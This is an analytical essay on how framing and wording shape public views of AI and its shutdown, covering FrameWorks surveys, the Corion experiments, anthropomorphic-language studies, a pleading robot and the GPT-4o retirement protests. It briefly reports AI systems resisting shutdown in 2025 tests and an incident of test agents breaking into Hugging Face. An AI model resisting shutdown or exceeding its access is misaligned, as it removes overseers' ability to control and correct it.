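The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) groups such assumptions into four "mindsets", meaning patterns of thinking that people take for granted.

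| Mindset | What people assume | What FrameWorks thinks they overlook |
|---|---|---|
| AI as innovation | AI is a helpful tool that makes life easier | Harm from less visible systems, such as those that score people for public services |
| AI versus humans | AI stands apart from people and may replace them | The people who build AI, run it and interpret its results |
| AI as a consumer product | AI is a luxury that some people can afford and others can't | The ways AI reproduces existing inequality |
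| Bad actors, not rigged systems | AI is objective, so any harm comes from somebody misusing it | Bias in the data, and the need to regulate the industry |

"AI as innovation" and "bad actors" are both versions of the tool picture. "AI versus humans" is closer to the agent or creature picture, because people who think this way see AI as more independent of humans than FrameWorks believes it is. The tool picture usually combines the idea that humans are in charge of AI with the idea that AI is neutral. FrameWorks wanted to persuade people of the first idea but not the second.

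### Five definitions

To find a good definition of AI, FrameWorks first tested five on 250 people recruited through Prolific. Participants defined AI in their own words and rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness". After some unrelated questions, each person read one of the five definitions, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data. According to FrameWorks, two worked best. One called AI a "computer process" for identifying patterns, and the other added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Both made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns and less likely to focus on it as sentient. Across all five groups, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

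Average scores on the nine statements also improved, and FrameWorks concluded that seeing a definition was enough to improve understanding. The pilot cannot establish that, because everyone read a definition and there was no comparison group. People may change their answers the second time they see a question, or repeat what they have just read. One of the nine statements was that AI is "designed to search for patterns in data", and the definitions had said nearly the same thing. Also, only about 50 people read each definition, too few to rank the definitions precisely.

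### Focus groups and three large surveys

FrameWorks also describes six two-hour focus groups, each with six people, held over Zoom between 7 and 10 August 2023. Participants discussed definitions of AI, values such as justice, and examples of AI in policing, child welfare and health care. After seeing the definition, they began to talk about AI as a process that needs people rather than as something objective or autonomous. The examples shifted the conversation from AI as a threat to humanity's existence towards how to prevent harm.

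Three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults provided stronger evidence. The FrameWorks Institute writes in its methods supplement that it used findings from the focus groups to choose messages for the surveys. But it dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, several months before the focus groups met, so the groups cannot have influenced the surveys if those dates are right.

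In each survey, FrameWorks randomly assigned people to read either a short message, which they had to keep on screen for at least 30 seconds, or nothing (the control group). Everyone then rated statements about AI, and FrameWorks converted the answers to scores from 0 to 100. The table shows the results FrameWorks published to support its recommendations.

| Message | Change compared with the control group | Statistical strength |
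|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Belief that AI is unbiased fell by about 3%; belief that biased AI causes harm rose by 2.8% to 7.2% | Two of the six results significant, two marginal |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | Belief that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4.4% and 6.2% | One significant, one marginal |
| AI echoes society's biases | Belief that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.8% | Not significant |
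| AI echoes the biases or interests of the powerful | The same belief rose by 6.5% | Significant |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Belief that AI is unbiased fell by 4.0% | Significant |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Belief that biased AI causes harm rose by 3.6% | Marginal |

Here, "significant" means that if the message had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear less than 5% of the time. For "marginal" results, the figure is between 5% and 10%. FrameWorks doesn't usually base recommendations on marginal results alone.

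The effects are small. If the control group's average score were 40, for example, a fall of 6.2% would be about two and a half points on the 100-point scale. Some of the effects may also be due to chance. The surveys tested 32 messages on several measures, and even if none of the messages worked, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on each measure, on average.

The result about needing humans is the most relevant to control, but it does not isolate the effect of the definition. Both versions of that message began with the statement that AI finds patterns and is not conscious, followed by a description of the people who choose the data, design the system, monitor it and use its results. Any of this could have changed readers' minds. The first survey did test two definitions on their own, but the published graphs leave out their results.

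The surveys also included questions about policies and about whether society could reduce bias in AI, but the published graphs show no effect on either. No question was about whether AI might take over or whether people could switch it off. The closest was about how much people supported halting existing companies' use and development of AI until an independent ethical assessment was complete. That is a legal pause, and someone could support it without considering whether the software would stop.

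### "Seemingly reassured"

The evidence that people were reassured comes from the focus groups and from individual interviews. FrameWorks interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024, asking each about AI before and after they read a message. According to the FrameWorks Institute, some participants argued at first that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over" human societies. They were "seemingly reassured" when told that AI has no consciousness, and began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control.

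FrameWorks welcomed this change, arguing that once what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns" have receded, people can focus on the parts of AI they can influence. This follows from the project's purpose, since a campaigner can't discuss how an algorithm affects families in the child welfare system if the audience would rather talk about robots enslaving humanity.

However, the interviews are weak evidence of what caused the change. FrameWorks does not report how many people were reassured, and it had no comparison group. In August 2024, every message opened with the statement about consciousness and then moved on to bias or corporate power, so the change of subject may have helped reassure people. The metaphors tested in December 2022 did not mention consciousness. People in a focus group may also go along with one another or with the researcher, and nobody checked whether the reassurance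 lasted.

Still, the message plausibly had this effect. Some people who rejected the extinction warning in the Rethink Priorities survey had already given AI's lack of consciousness as a reason not to worry, and FrameWorks gave the same reason to people who did not yet have it.

### What the reassurance leaves out

But a system does not need to be conscious to resist shutdown. People reassured in this way have replaced the creature picture with the tool picture. If they later hear about a system interfering with its own shutdown, they may dismiss the report or decide that the machine must be conscious. Researchers have not tested how they would react.

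The message also doesn't address the worry that FrameWorks found in 2020. Participants imagined robots taking over because they expected the technology to keep improving, and a system can become more capable without becoming conscious.

Human involvement doesn't guarantee control either. In the 2025 shutdown tests, AI systems resisted being shut down although nobody had planned for them to. Telling the public that people take part at every stage is a good way to explain who is responsible, but it doesn't show that those people can predict or stop everything the system does.

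The tests also predate recent developments in AI. The surveys ended in March 2023 and the last interviews took place in August 2024, before the shutdown tests of 2025 and the more capable agents of 2026. FrameWorks had chosen to focus on predictive algorithms, and its definition suits them well. A program that estimates a patient's risk produces a number, and somebody else decides what to do next. An agent also relies on patterns learned from data, but it uses them to carry out a series of actions. A definition that leaves out those actions is accurate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how to stop an agent.

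The first survey included the statement that AI "can do everything it needs on its own". FrameWorks counted agreement as a misconception, which was reasonable for the systems of 2022. People still build and maintain today's agents, but an agent may work through a long task without anyone approving each step. A respondent who agreed with the statement now might be thinking of such agents rather than a conscious machine.

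Audiences have also changed. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (Kendall-Taylor, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. A message that calmed people in 2023 may have less effect on an audience that is already more critical of AI.

### The case for calming people down

FrameWorks sets takeover fears aside because, it argues, the "AI versus humans" mindset can keep people from understanding how AI amplifies human bias. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports a similar concern among specialists interviewed before ChatGPT appeared, who thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing problems. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

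Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they seemed to lower ratings of how serious present harms are by 0.42 points out of 10, but the effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Across all groups in that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

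This weakens the claim that people can only worry about so much at once, but discussing one risk could still leave less time for another. A public meeting lasts an hour or two, so talking about robot uprisings leaves less time for child welfare algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi measured how concerned people were after reading a few headlines, while FrameWorks observed what people chose to talk about.

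FrameWorks also worries about fatalism. Someone who thinks of AI as an unstoppable outside force may see no point in regulating it or demanding an off switch. If so, a message that humans are in charge could increase support for shutdown rules, even if it makes AI seem less likely to resist shutdown. The focus groups offer some support for this, since the definition seemed to give participants a sense that people could decide how to use AI. The published survey results do not show whether the definition made anyone feel more able to act.

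FrameWorks' most direct answer to the objection is that the definition was never supposed to be complete. It describes the definition as a starting point that lets campaigners introduce "greater complexity over time". It also admits that calling AI a data process without human awareness might lead people to think AI is free of human error, so it recommends explaining bias as well. It has not yet recommended explaining that a system without awareness can still do things nobody intended.

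Such an addition need not weaken the message about bias, because explaining bias does not require reassuring people about control. FrameWorks found that a definition alone did not persuade people that AI could be biased. The messages that AI is only as good as its data worked better, and they did not mention consciousness. A campaigner could use them to explain unfair policing software without promising that AI will remain under control.

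### The August 2026 toolkit

AI agents had become much more prominent by the time the FrameWorks Institute turned its research into a practical guide, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The guide keeps most of the earlier advice. It recommends that communicators explain how AI works, distinguish it from human intelligence, show the people behind it, connect it to institutions such as schools and hospitals, and propose collective solutions. It also keeps the echo and amplifier metaphors and the emphasis on justice.

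The definition is now a little broader, describing AI as finding patterns in data and using them "to make predictions or support decisions". This includes what people do with the results, but still assumes that AI advises and someone else acts. The guide does not discuss agents.

Its advice on wording is more restrictive. FrameWorks recommends the definition partly because it counters "myths about consciousness or autonomy", treating two separate traits as one. It also advises communicators to avoid describing AI as though it had "its own intentions, motivations, or agency", and states in its sample message that AI "is not an independent force".

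This advice helps counter the picture of AI as a creature, but it also discourages the language people need to picture AI as an agent. It is hard to explain why a system would interfere with a shutdown without saying that it was pursuing a goal. Repeating the definition "early" and "often", as the advice recommends, makes it even harder to add complexity later, because the audience will have heard many times that autonomy is a myth.

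The guide also leaves out the earlier caution that people might assume a machine without human awareness is objective. It warns instead that people who think AI is intelligent in a human sense may treat its outputs as objective. Both could be true of different people, but communicators who read only the guide will learn about only the second.

A communicator could describe shutdown resistance without attributing feelings to AI or excusing the companies that train it. They could explain that AI isn't conscious, but that the way companies train it can lead it to put finishing a task ahead of an instruction to stop, so companies must build and test reliable ways of stopping it. FrameWorks has not tested anything like this explanation, and some listeners might find it more confusing than the simple definition.

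Some commentators already emphasize human choices when discussing AI agents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, published that September, calls the incident "a chain of poor human decisions" and rejects the idea that a rogue AI escaped. This places responsibility on people, as FrameWorks would want. But after people make poor decisions about a system, it can still do something they never asked for, and an account that mentions only the decisions gives the public little reason to ask whether the system could be stopped.

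## Two experiments on how a description of AI changes what readers fear

The FrameWorks message combined the claims that AI finds patterns, that it is not conscious, and that people run it. To learn which kind of claim affects fear, researchers have to vary one thing at a time. Pauketat and colleagues varied what an AI system could do and feel. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and three colleagues, varied how human the wording made AI sound while trying to keep the facts the same. Neither team set out to study shutdown, but the AI in the first study could switch itself on, and Hou's team asked whether people might lose the ability to turn advanced AI off.

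### An assistant that switches itself on

Pauketat and colleagues began with three pilot studies, involving 374 people, to find out what Americans understand by autonomy and sentience. People linked autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another group, who ranked lists of capacities, treated humanlike intelligence and being alive as part of sentience, and free will as part of both ideas, so the two already overlapped in people's minds before the experiments.

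In the experiments, participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the autonomy experiment, about half of the 254 participants read seven statements describing Corion as autonomous, including that it "can turn themselves on at any time". In the example that followed, a breeze cools the room, and Corion switches itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The others read that Corion "cannot turn themselves on ever", and in their example it stays off during the breeze until someone needs a new calculation.

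The sentience experiment, with 256 people, used the same breeze, but Corion felt either "intense pleasure" or nothing. Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the descriptions into four versions of Corion. The table gives Pauketat and colleagues' own examples of each combination. The match with the four pictures is only a rough interpretation.

| Corion's traits | Examples | Nearest picture |
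|---|---|---|
| Neither | A calculator, a smart TV | Tool |
| Autonomous only | ChatGPT, a robot vacuum cleaner | Agent |
| Sentient only | A computer made from living brain cells | Creature, but one that cannot act on its feelings |
| Both | The android Data in *Star Trek* | Creature |

The autonomous Corion drops its task when something else interests it, unlike the agent in the usual argument about shutdown, which resists because it is trying to finish the task it was given. Corion also switches itself on, which is different from refusing to be switched off, although a reader might reasonably conclude that an off switch wouldn't keep it off for long.

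After the description, everyone read the same story about Corion's bad day at work. Its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. The story may have made people somewhat sympathetic to Corion, whichever description they had read.

### How one trait suggests the other

Participants rated Corion's autonomy and sentience from 0 to 100, and their ratings matched the descriptions. The autonomous Corion scored 75 for autonomy and the other version 12, while the sentient Corion scored 69 for sentience and the unfeeling one 6.

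Readers also drew conclusions about the trait their text left out. Those who read that Corion was autonomous rated it about 30 points more sentient than those who read that it was not. Those who read that Corion was sentient rated it about 37 points more autonomous than those who read that it had no feelings. Readers therefore inferred autonomy from sentience more strongly than they inferred sentience from autonomy. The two larger experiments found the same imbalance.

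This may help explain why FrameWorks' participants seemed reassured to hear that AI isn't conscious. If people take feelings as a sign that a machine acts on its own, then telling them it has no feelings will also suggest that it does not act on its own. The sentience experiment fits this explanation but cannot confirm it, because every participant read either that Corion had feelings or that it lacked them. No group read a neutral description, so the 37-point gap in autonomy ratings could have arisen because one text raised them, the other lowered them, or both.

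People inferred much less about one trait from the other when the text described both. In the autonomy experiment, the description of Corion's independence accounted for about 30% of the variation in how sentient people thought it was (converted from the published effect size). In the larger experiments, where the text also stated whether Corion could feel, independence accounted for about 2%. Similarly, the description of Corion's feelings accounted for about 40% of the variation in how independent people thought it was when they read only about feelings, but 4% or 5% when they read about both traits.

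Someone who explains a case of shutdown resistance by describing only the system's independence may leave many listeners imagining a creature. Adding that the system feels nothing should prevent most of that. However, Corion was imaginary, and participants had no reason to doubt what they read about it. People may be less willing to accept that a chatbot they use every day feels nothing.

### Threat, moral concern and bans

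Participants next answered questions about AI in general, on scales from 1 to 7. The questions on harm included whether AI may harm future generations. Those on moral treatment included whether AI systems deserve respect and whether it is wrong to damage them without their consent. Participants also rated their support for banning certain kinds of advanced AI.

The table shows how much each trait changed the answers, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread around the average. In the autonomy experiment, perceived harm rose by 0.28 standard deviations, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. The figures for the two combined experiments are conversions from the published test results.

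| Experiment | Trait | Perceived harm from AI | Moral treatment of AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (254 people) | Autonomy | +0.28 | +0.44 | No clear effect |
| Sentience (256) | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.24, just short of significance | +0.30 |
| Combined (741) | Autonomy | +0.24 | +0.22 | No clear effect |
| Combined (741) | Sentience | No clear effect | +0.41 | −0.15 |
| Combined (1,451) | Autonomy | +0.11 | +0.24 | No clear effect |
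| Combined (1,451) | Sentience | No clear effect | +0.28 | No clear effect |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment that included it. Sentience did so only when the text didn't say whether the AI was autonomous, so readers could assume that an AI with feelings would also act for itself. When the text did say, sentience made no clear difference. This suggests that the creature picture frightens people mostly because of what the creature might do. Another possible explanation, from Pauketat and colleagues, is that the experiments combining both traits took place after ChatGPT appeared, when people were reading different things about AI in the news.

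The effects on fear were small. In the largest experiment, describing the assistant as autonomous raised perceived harm by perhaps a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale, and the result was barely significant. A much larger effect would have been surprising, since participants read only one page about an imaginary assistant and then answered questions about AI in general, about which they already had opinions.

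Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases moral concern more than autonomy does. The experiments that combined the two traits support this, though only narrowly in the larger one. When people read about a single trait, however, autonomy had the larger effect. In the largest experiment, moral concern was clearly lower only among people whose Corion had neither trait, so even an autonomous Corion that felt nothing attracted some concern. Someone who thinks it wrong to damage an AI system might also hesitate to switch one off, but the published measures do not include a question about switching one off.

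The results on bans are hard to interpret. Describing the AI as sentient raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last, while describing it as autonomous never clearly changed support. People who thought AI more harmful tended to favour bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, but a small rise in fear may have been too weak to affect policy views. The bans were also a poor remedy for the problem in the story, since they covered such things as sentient AI and "AI-enhanced humans". Someone worried about an assistant that switches itself on might prefer a law requiring a more reliable switch.

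Pauketat and colleagues also averaged the effects across all four experiments and all seven measures, and got 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages are much larger than the effects on fear because they include the ratings of Corion itself, which changed greatly. Overall, sentience influenced people's reactions more than autonomy did, but the averages do not show that it frightened them more.

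### Humanlike words for the same product

A writer can also make an AI system sound more human without claiming it can do anything more. Critics worry that such wording leads people to trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, who chose one product from each of several invented pairs, such as two drones or two legal advice systems. The researchers described one randomly chosen product in each pair in humanlike terms and the other plainly. In the humanlike descriptions, products knew, decided, monitored or chose things, had "neurons", or told their users things.

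When people chose which product they would trust more for their own use, they picked the one with the humanlike description 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The results differed somewhat between products. In the first of two studies, people chose drones described as acting for themselves only 43% of the time. In the second, they chose personal assistants and recommendation systems described that way 55% of the time.

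The word "chooses" may make a drone sound dangerous and an assistant sound helpful, so it could support the agent picture in one setting and the assistant picture in another. But Inie and colleagues made many comparisons, and a few would probably have shown a difference by chance. The type of product may also have mattered more than the type of verb, because people had preferred the humanlike assistants and recommendation systems in the first study too, when the wording was about thinking instead of acting.

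Participants had to pick one product from each pair, so the study measured which product they preferred, not how much they trusted either one. Some explained that they had chosen the lesser of two evils. One said they would trust AI to transport goods sooner than people.

### The same articles in two styles

Hou's team tested a wider range of opinions. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 people in the United States who had no background in computer science, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of edited articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that companies such as Netflix and Amazon use to suggest films and products.

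Hou and colleagues wrote a humanlike and a plain version of each packet. Both versions state that nobody fully understands language models, but the humanlike one refers to how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the plain one to "the mechanisms behind them". The two main edits were to replace verbs associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and to rewrite sentences so that people used the model to do something instead of the model doing it.

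Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. For loss of control, they rated three statements before reading: that AI can influence opinions and decisions, that people may rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. After reading, they rated three different statements: that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, that people may be unable to control the harm it does, and that they may no longer be able to turn it off once it is advanced enough.

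The published appendix gives only each group's average for all three statements combined, so it does not show how many people agreed that humans might lose the ability to turn AI off. Other researchers could work this out from the anonymised answers, which Hou and colleagues have put online.

The table shows the averages on a five-point scale, where a higher score means more agreement. The last row is for a separate group of 97 people, who read an openly alarming packet.

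| Packet | Readers | Before | After | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Alarming | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, but it probably would have fallen even if nobody had read anything, because it is easier to agree that AI can influence opinions than that people may be unable to turn it off. The fall alone is therefore not evidence that reading about AI made people less worried. The relevant comparison is how much agreement fell in each group.

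### What the Bayes factors show

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data, instead of an ordinary significance test. When a significance test finds no clear difference, researchers can't tell whether there is no effect or the study was too small to find it.

Suppose a coin is either normal or has heads on both sides, and it lands heads three times in a row. A two-headed coin would do this every time, but a normal coin only one time in eight. The result is therefore eight times as likely if the coin has two heads, so the Bayes factor in favour of that explanation is 8.

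For loss of control, with both topics combined, the Bayes factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect, meaning the answers were about seven times as likely if the humanlike wording made no difference as if it made one. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between one third and 3 is inconclusive.

A Bayes factor of 7 against an effect means the odds are seven to one against it only if the effect seemed as likely as not beforehand. Someone who had thought there was an 80% chance that wording matters should now think the chance is about 36%.

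The results differed by topic. For recommendation systems, the factor was 4.88 in favour of no effect. For language models it was 1.94, which is inconclusive. Worry about language models rose slightly more, or fell slightly less, among people who read the humanlike packet than among those who read the plain one. For recommendation systems it was the other way round. These small differences almost cancelled out when the researchers combined the topics. It therefore remains unclear whether a humanlike description changes how much people worry about language models, the technology behind the AI agents in the shutdown tests.

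The factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues expected any effect to be around half a point on the five-point scale. If they had expected half as much, the factor for recommendation systems would have dropped to 2.58, which is inconclusive. The study is therefore better at ruling out a large effect of wording than a small one, which matters because framing effects are usually small.

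In a few places, the editing also changed the content. The humanlike packet about language models mentioned a team working out how to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue". In the plain version, the same team was looking for ways to ensure "predictable and reliable outcomes". Readers of the humanlike version therefore got a stronger hint that AI might escape control. Even if they had become clearly more worried, it would have been hard to tell whether the style or the hint was the cause.

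The combined results also pointed towards no effect on the other opinions, except for whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, where the evidence of an effect was inconclusive.

### An openly alarming packet

Hou and colleagues included the alarming packet to check that a single reading session could change people's opinions at all. The packet contained extracts from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on tests in which models acted against people to avoid being shut down.

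The packet changed some opinions. Ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. This evidence is especially good because the question was the same before and after. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37) but rose in the other four groups.

The result on loss of control, however, was inconclusive, with a factor of 1.47 in favour of no change. This is surprising, since these readers had just seen a report of AI resisting shutdown. A possible explanation is that the later statements were harder to agree with, and Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Greater worry could have offset most of the drop in agreement that the new statements would otherwise have caused.

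Comparing the groups avoids this problem. All five started within 0.06 points of one another and later rated the same three statements. Those who had read the alarming packet averaged 3.07, compared with about 2.85 for the language model packets and 2.47 for the recommendation system packets. The alarming packet probably made people more worried about control than a neutral article would have. However, Hou and colleagues do not report a test of this comparison, and 97 people is a fairly small group.

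The same comparison suggests that the topic of an article matters more than its style. Scores fell by about 0.35 points among the 337 people who read about language models and by about 0.72 among the 381 who read about recommendation systems. That is a difference of 0.37, compared with at most 0.12 between the humanlike and plain versions. People who had spent half an hour on film suggestions were probably thinking of those systems when they rated the statements, and it is hard to imagine a film recommendation system resisting being turned off.

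Participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who read the alarming packet used more humanlike phrases the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, below their own threshold for moderate evidence. They found little sign that the humanlike packets had the same effect. People may pick up humanlike language more from dramatic ideas about AI than from an author's choice of verbs, but this experiment is only weak evidence for that.

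### Changing the facts and changing the words

The two studies suggest that new facts about AI affect people more than new words for the same facts. Pauketat and colleagues varied what Corion could do but used "themselves" for it in every version, even when it could do nothing without help, so the difference in fear came mainly from its abilities. Hou and colleagues mostly varied the wording, and readers don't learn that a language model can switch itself on from an article that says it "decides" something.

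The best evidence that facts matter more than wording comes from within Hou and colleagues' study, where people answered the same questions after reading about different topics. Comparing effect sizes across the two studies is less convincing. In Pauketat and colleagues' largest experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations. The difference between Hou and colleagues' humanlike and plain packets about language models was larger, at about 0.17, but not statistically significant. They had 337 readers for that comparison and would have needed more than 2,000 to detect an effect of 0.11 reliably, so they could have missed an effect of wording as large as that of autonomy.

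These results give communicators some freedom in how they describe an AI agent. The FrameWorks guide advises against wording that gives AI intentions or agency, but Hou and colleagues found no clear sign that such wording changes people's views on control. To help the public understand a case of shutdown resistance, a writer would probably do better to explain what the system did and whether people could still stop it than to search for neutral verbs. However, Hou and colleagues did not ask whether readers thought AI could feel anything, so humanlike wording might encourage the picture of AI as a creature without affecting any of the opinions they measured.

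Each participant also took part only once and answered soon after reading. The effects of language may build up over years of headlines, or over months of talking to a chatbot that presents itself as a companion. Cheng and colleagues found that humanlike comparisons became more common over 16 months, a change that a single session could not have shown.

Pauketat and colleagues and Hou and colleagues recruited all their participants from Americans on Prolific, who may differ from the public in ways that are hard to correct for. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) used a Prolific sample that matched American adults in age, gender and political party, but they were still slightly better educated and more optimistic about AI than the public. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* recruited people more carefully, matching them to census figures that included income and education, and then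 weighted the answers to correct any remaining differences. The descriptions in the two experiments might have a larger or smaller effect on people who are more wary of AI.

Both studies also measured only people's stated opinions. No participant had to decide whether to switch off a system that was still working, or one that had asked them not to.

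## When users fought to keep a model switched on: GPT-4o and other companions

People sometimes resist shutting down a robot or an AI model. In a 2018 experiment, some participants left a robot running after it begged them not to switch it off. In August 2025, protests by ChatGPT users led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, a model it had just withdrawn. Some of those users were still campaigning for it in October 2026.

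### A robot that asked to stay on

Aike Horstmann and colleagues described the experiment in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). Each of 85 people planned a week's schedule with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted in a friendly, humanlike way with some people and kept to the task like a machine with the others. At the end, participants could choose to switch it off. For 43 of them, the robot then said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to.

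Of those 43 people, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had stayed silent. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its wishes. Others were surprised, or worried about doing something wrong. Someone afraid of spoiling an experiment may leave a robot running without believing it has feelings, so pity explains only some of the refusals. The participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on.

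People hesitated longest to switch the robot off when it had behaved like a machine until it begged to stay on. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed of the robot. A plea can therefore make people hesitate even if they have had no chance to grow fond of the machine.

Someone who pictures the robot as a creature will find its objection natural, since living things avoid harm, and will see a reason to respect it. Someone who pictures it as an agent will find the objection just as predictable if staying on would help it reach a goal, but will see no reason for sympathy, because pleading is one of the means it might choose. Someone who pictures it as a tool will see the plea as a line that somebody wrote, which it was in this case.

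This difference could matter in a real shutdown, because a system that cannot reach its off switch might still be able to talk to the person who controls it. The experiments with Corion suggest that people who think the system has feelings would be most open to persuasion, since participants who read that Corion had feelings generally showed more moral concern for AI.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

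OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no transition period and that people who reopened an old conversation found themselves talking to a new model.

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said the model would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

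Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that said "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and credited it with helping the author through depression. Altman acknowledged that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. But when he admitted that suddenly removing the models was a mistake, he described them as something people "depended on in their workflows", as a company might when apologising for discontinuing a tool.

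A second dispute followed in September, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI described this as a safety measure, but some users petitioned the company to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. OpenAI acknowledged that some of them would be frustrated, but said that retiring old models let it focus on the models most people used.

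The protests resumed, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, protesters argued in one petition that the 0.1% figure was misleading because free users could not select GPT-4o and the system kept moving paying users to GPT-5. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures.

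OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use the model in customised chatbots until 3 April 2026. It also stayed available through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for API access.

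Even then, OpenAI could keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and run it again. "Shutting down" a model can mean removing it from a menu, ending all public access or deleting every copy. People who imagine a robot with a switch on its back may think only of the last of these, because switching it off seems to end its life.

### What the protesters said they had lost

Three studies counted posts, mostly on the social network X, rather than the people who wrote them. None had a separate category for death.

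*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers labelled each post with whichever of ten codes applied. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) sorted 150 posts from the first 48 hours into one category each. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them by theme, reason and demand.

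| Study | Posts counted | Relationship or attachment | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English | 27% | 13% |
| Naito | 76 in English | 38% | 13% |
| Naito | 74 in Japanese | 78% | 5% |
| Wu | 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o | 37% | 11% |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the categories differ. For Naito, "practical use" here combines posts about performance with posts about habits and daily life. For Wu, it means personalised support and a shared history of working together, which is also partly about a relationship.

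In all three studies, relationships came up more often than practical use. Lai's figures understate the gap, because only 3.7% of posts received the code for productivity and most of the 13% must have come from a code for feeling valued and understood. Lai's keyword search also found words of grief, attachment and betrayal, such as "friend", "soul" and "goodbye", in about 14% of posts. A few people wrote openly of a death. One ended a farewell with "Rest in latent space, my love", a reference to the mathematical space in which a model represents meanings.

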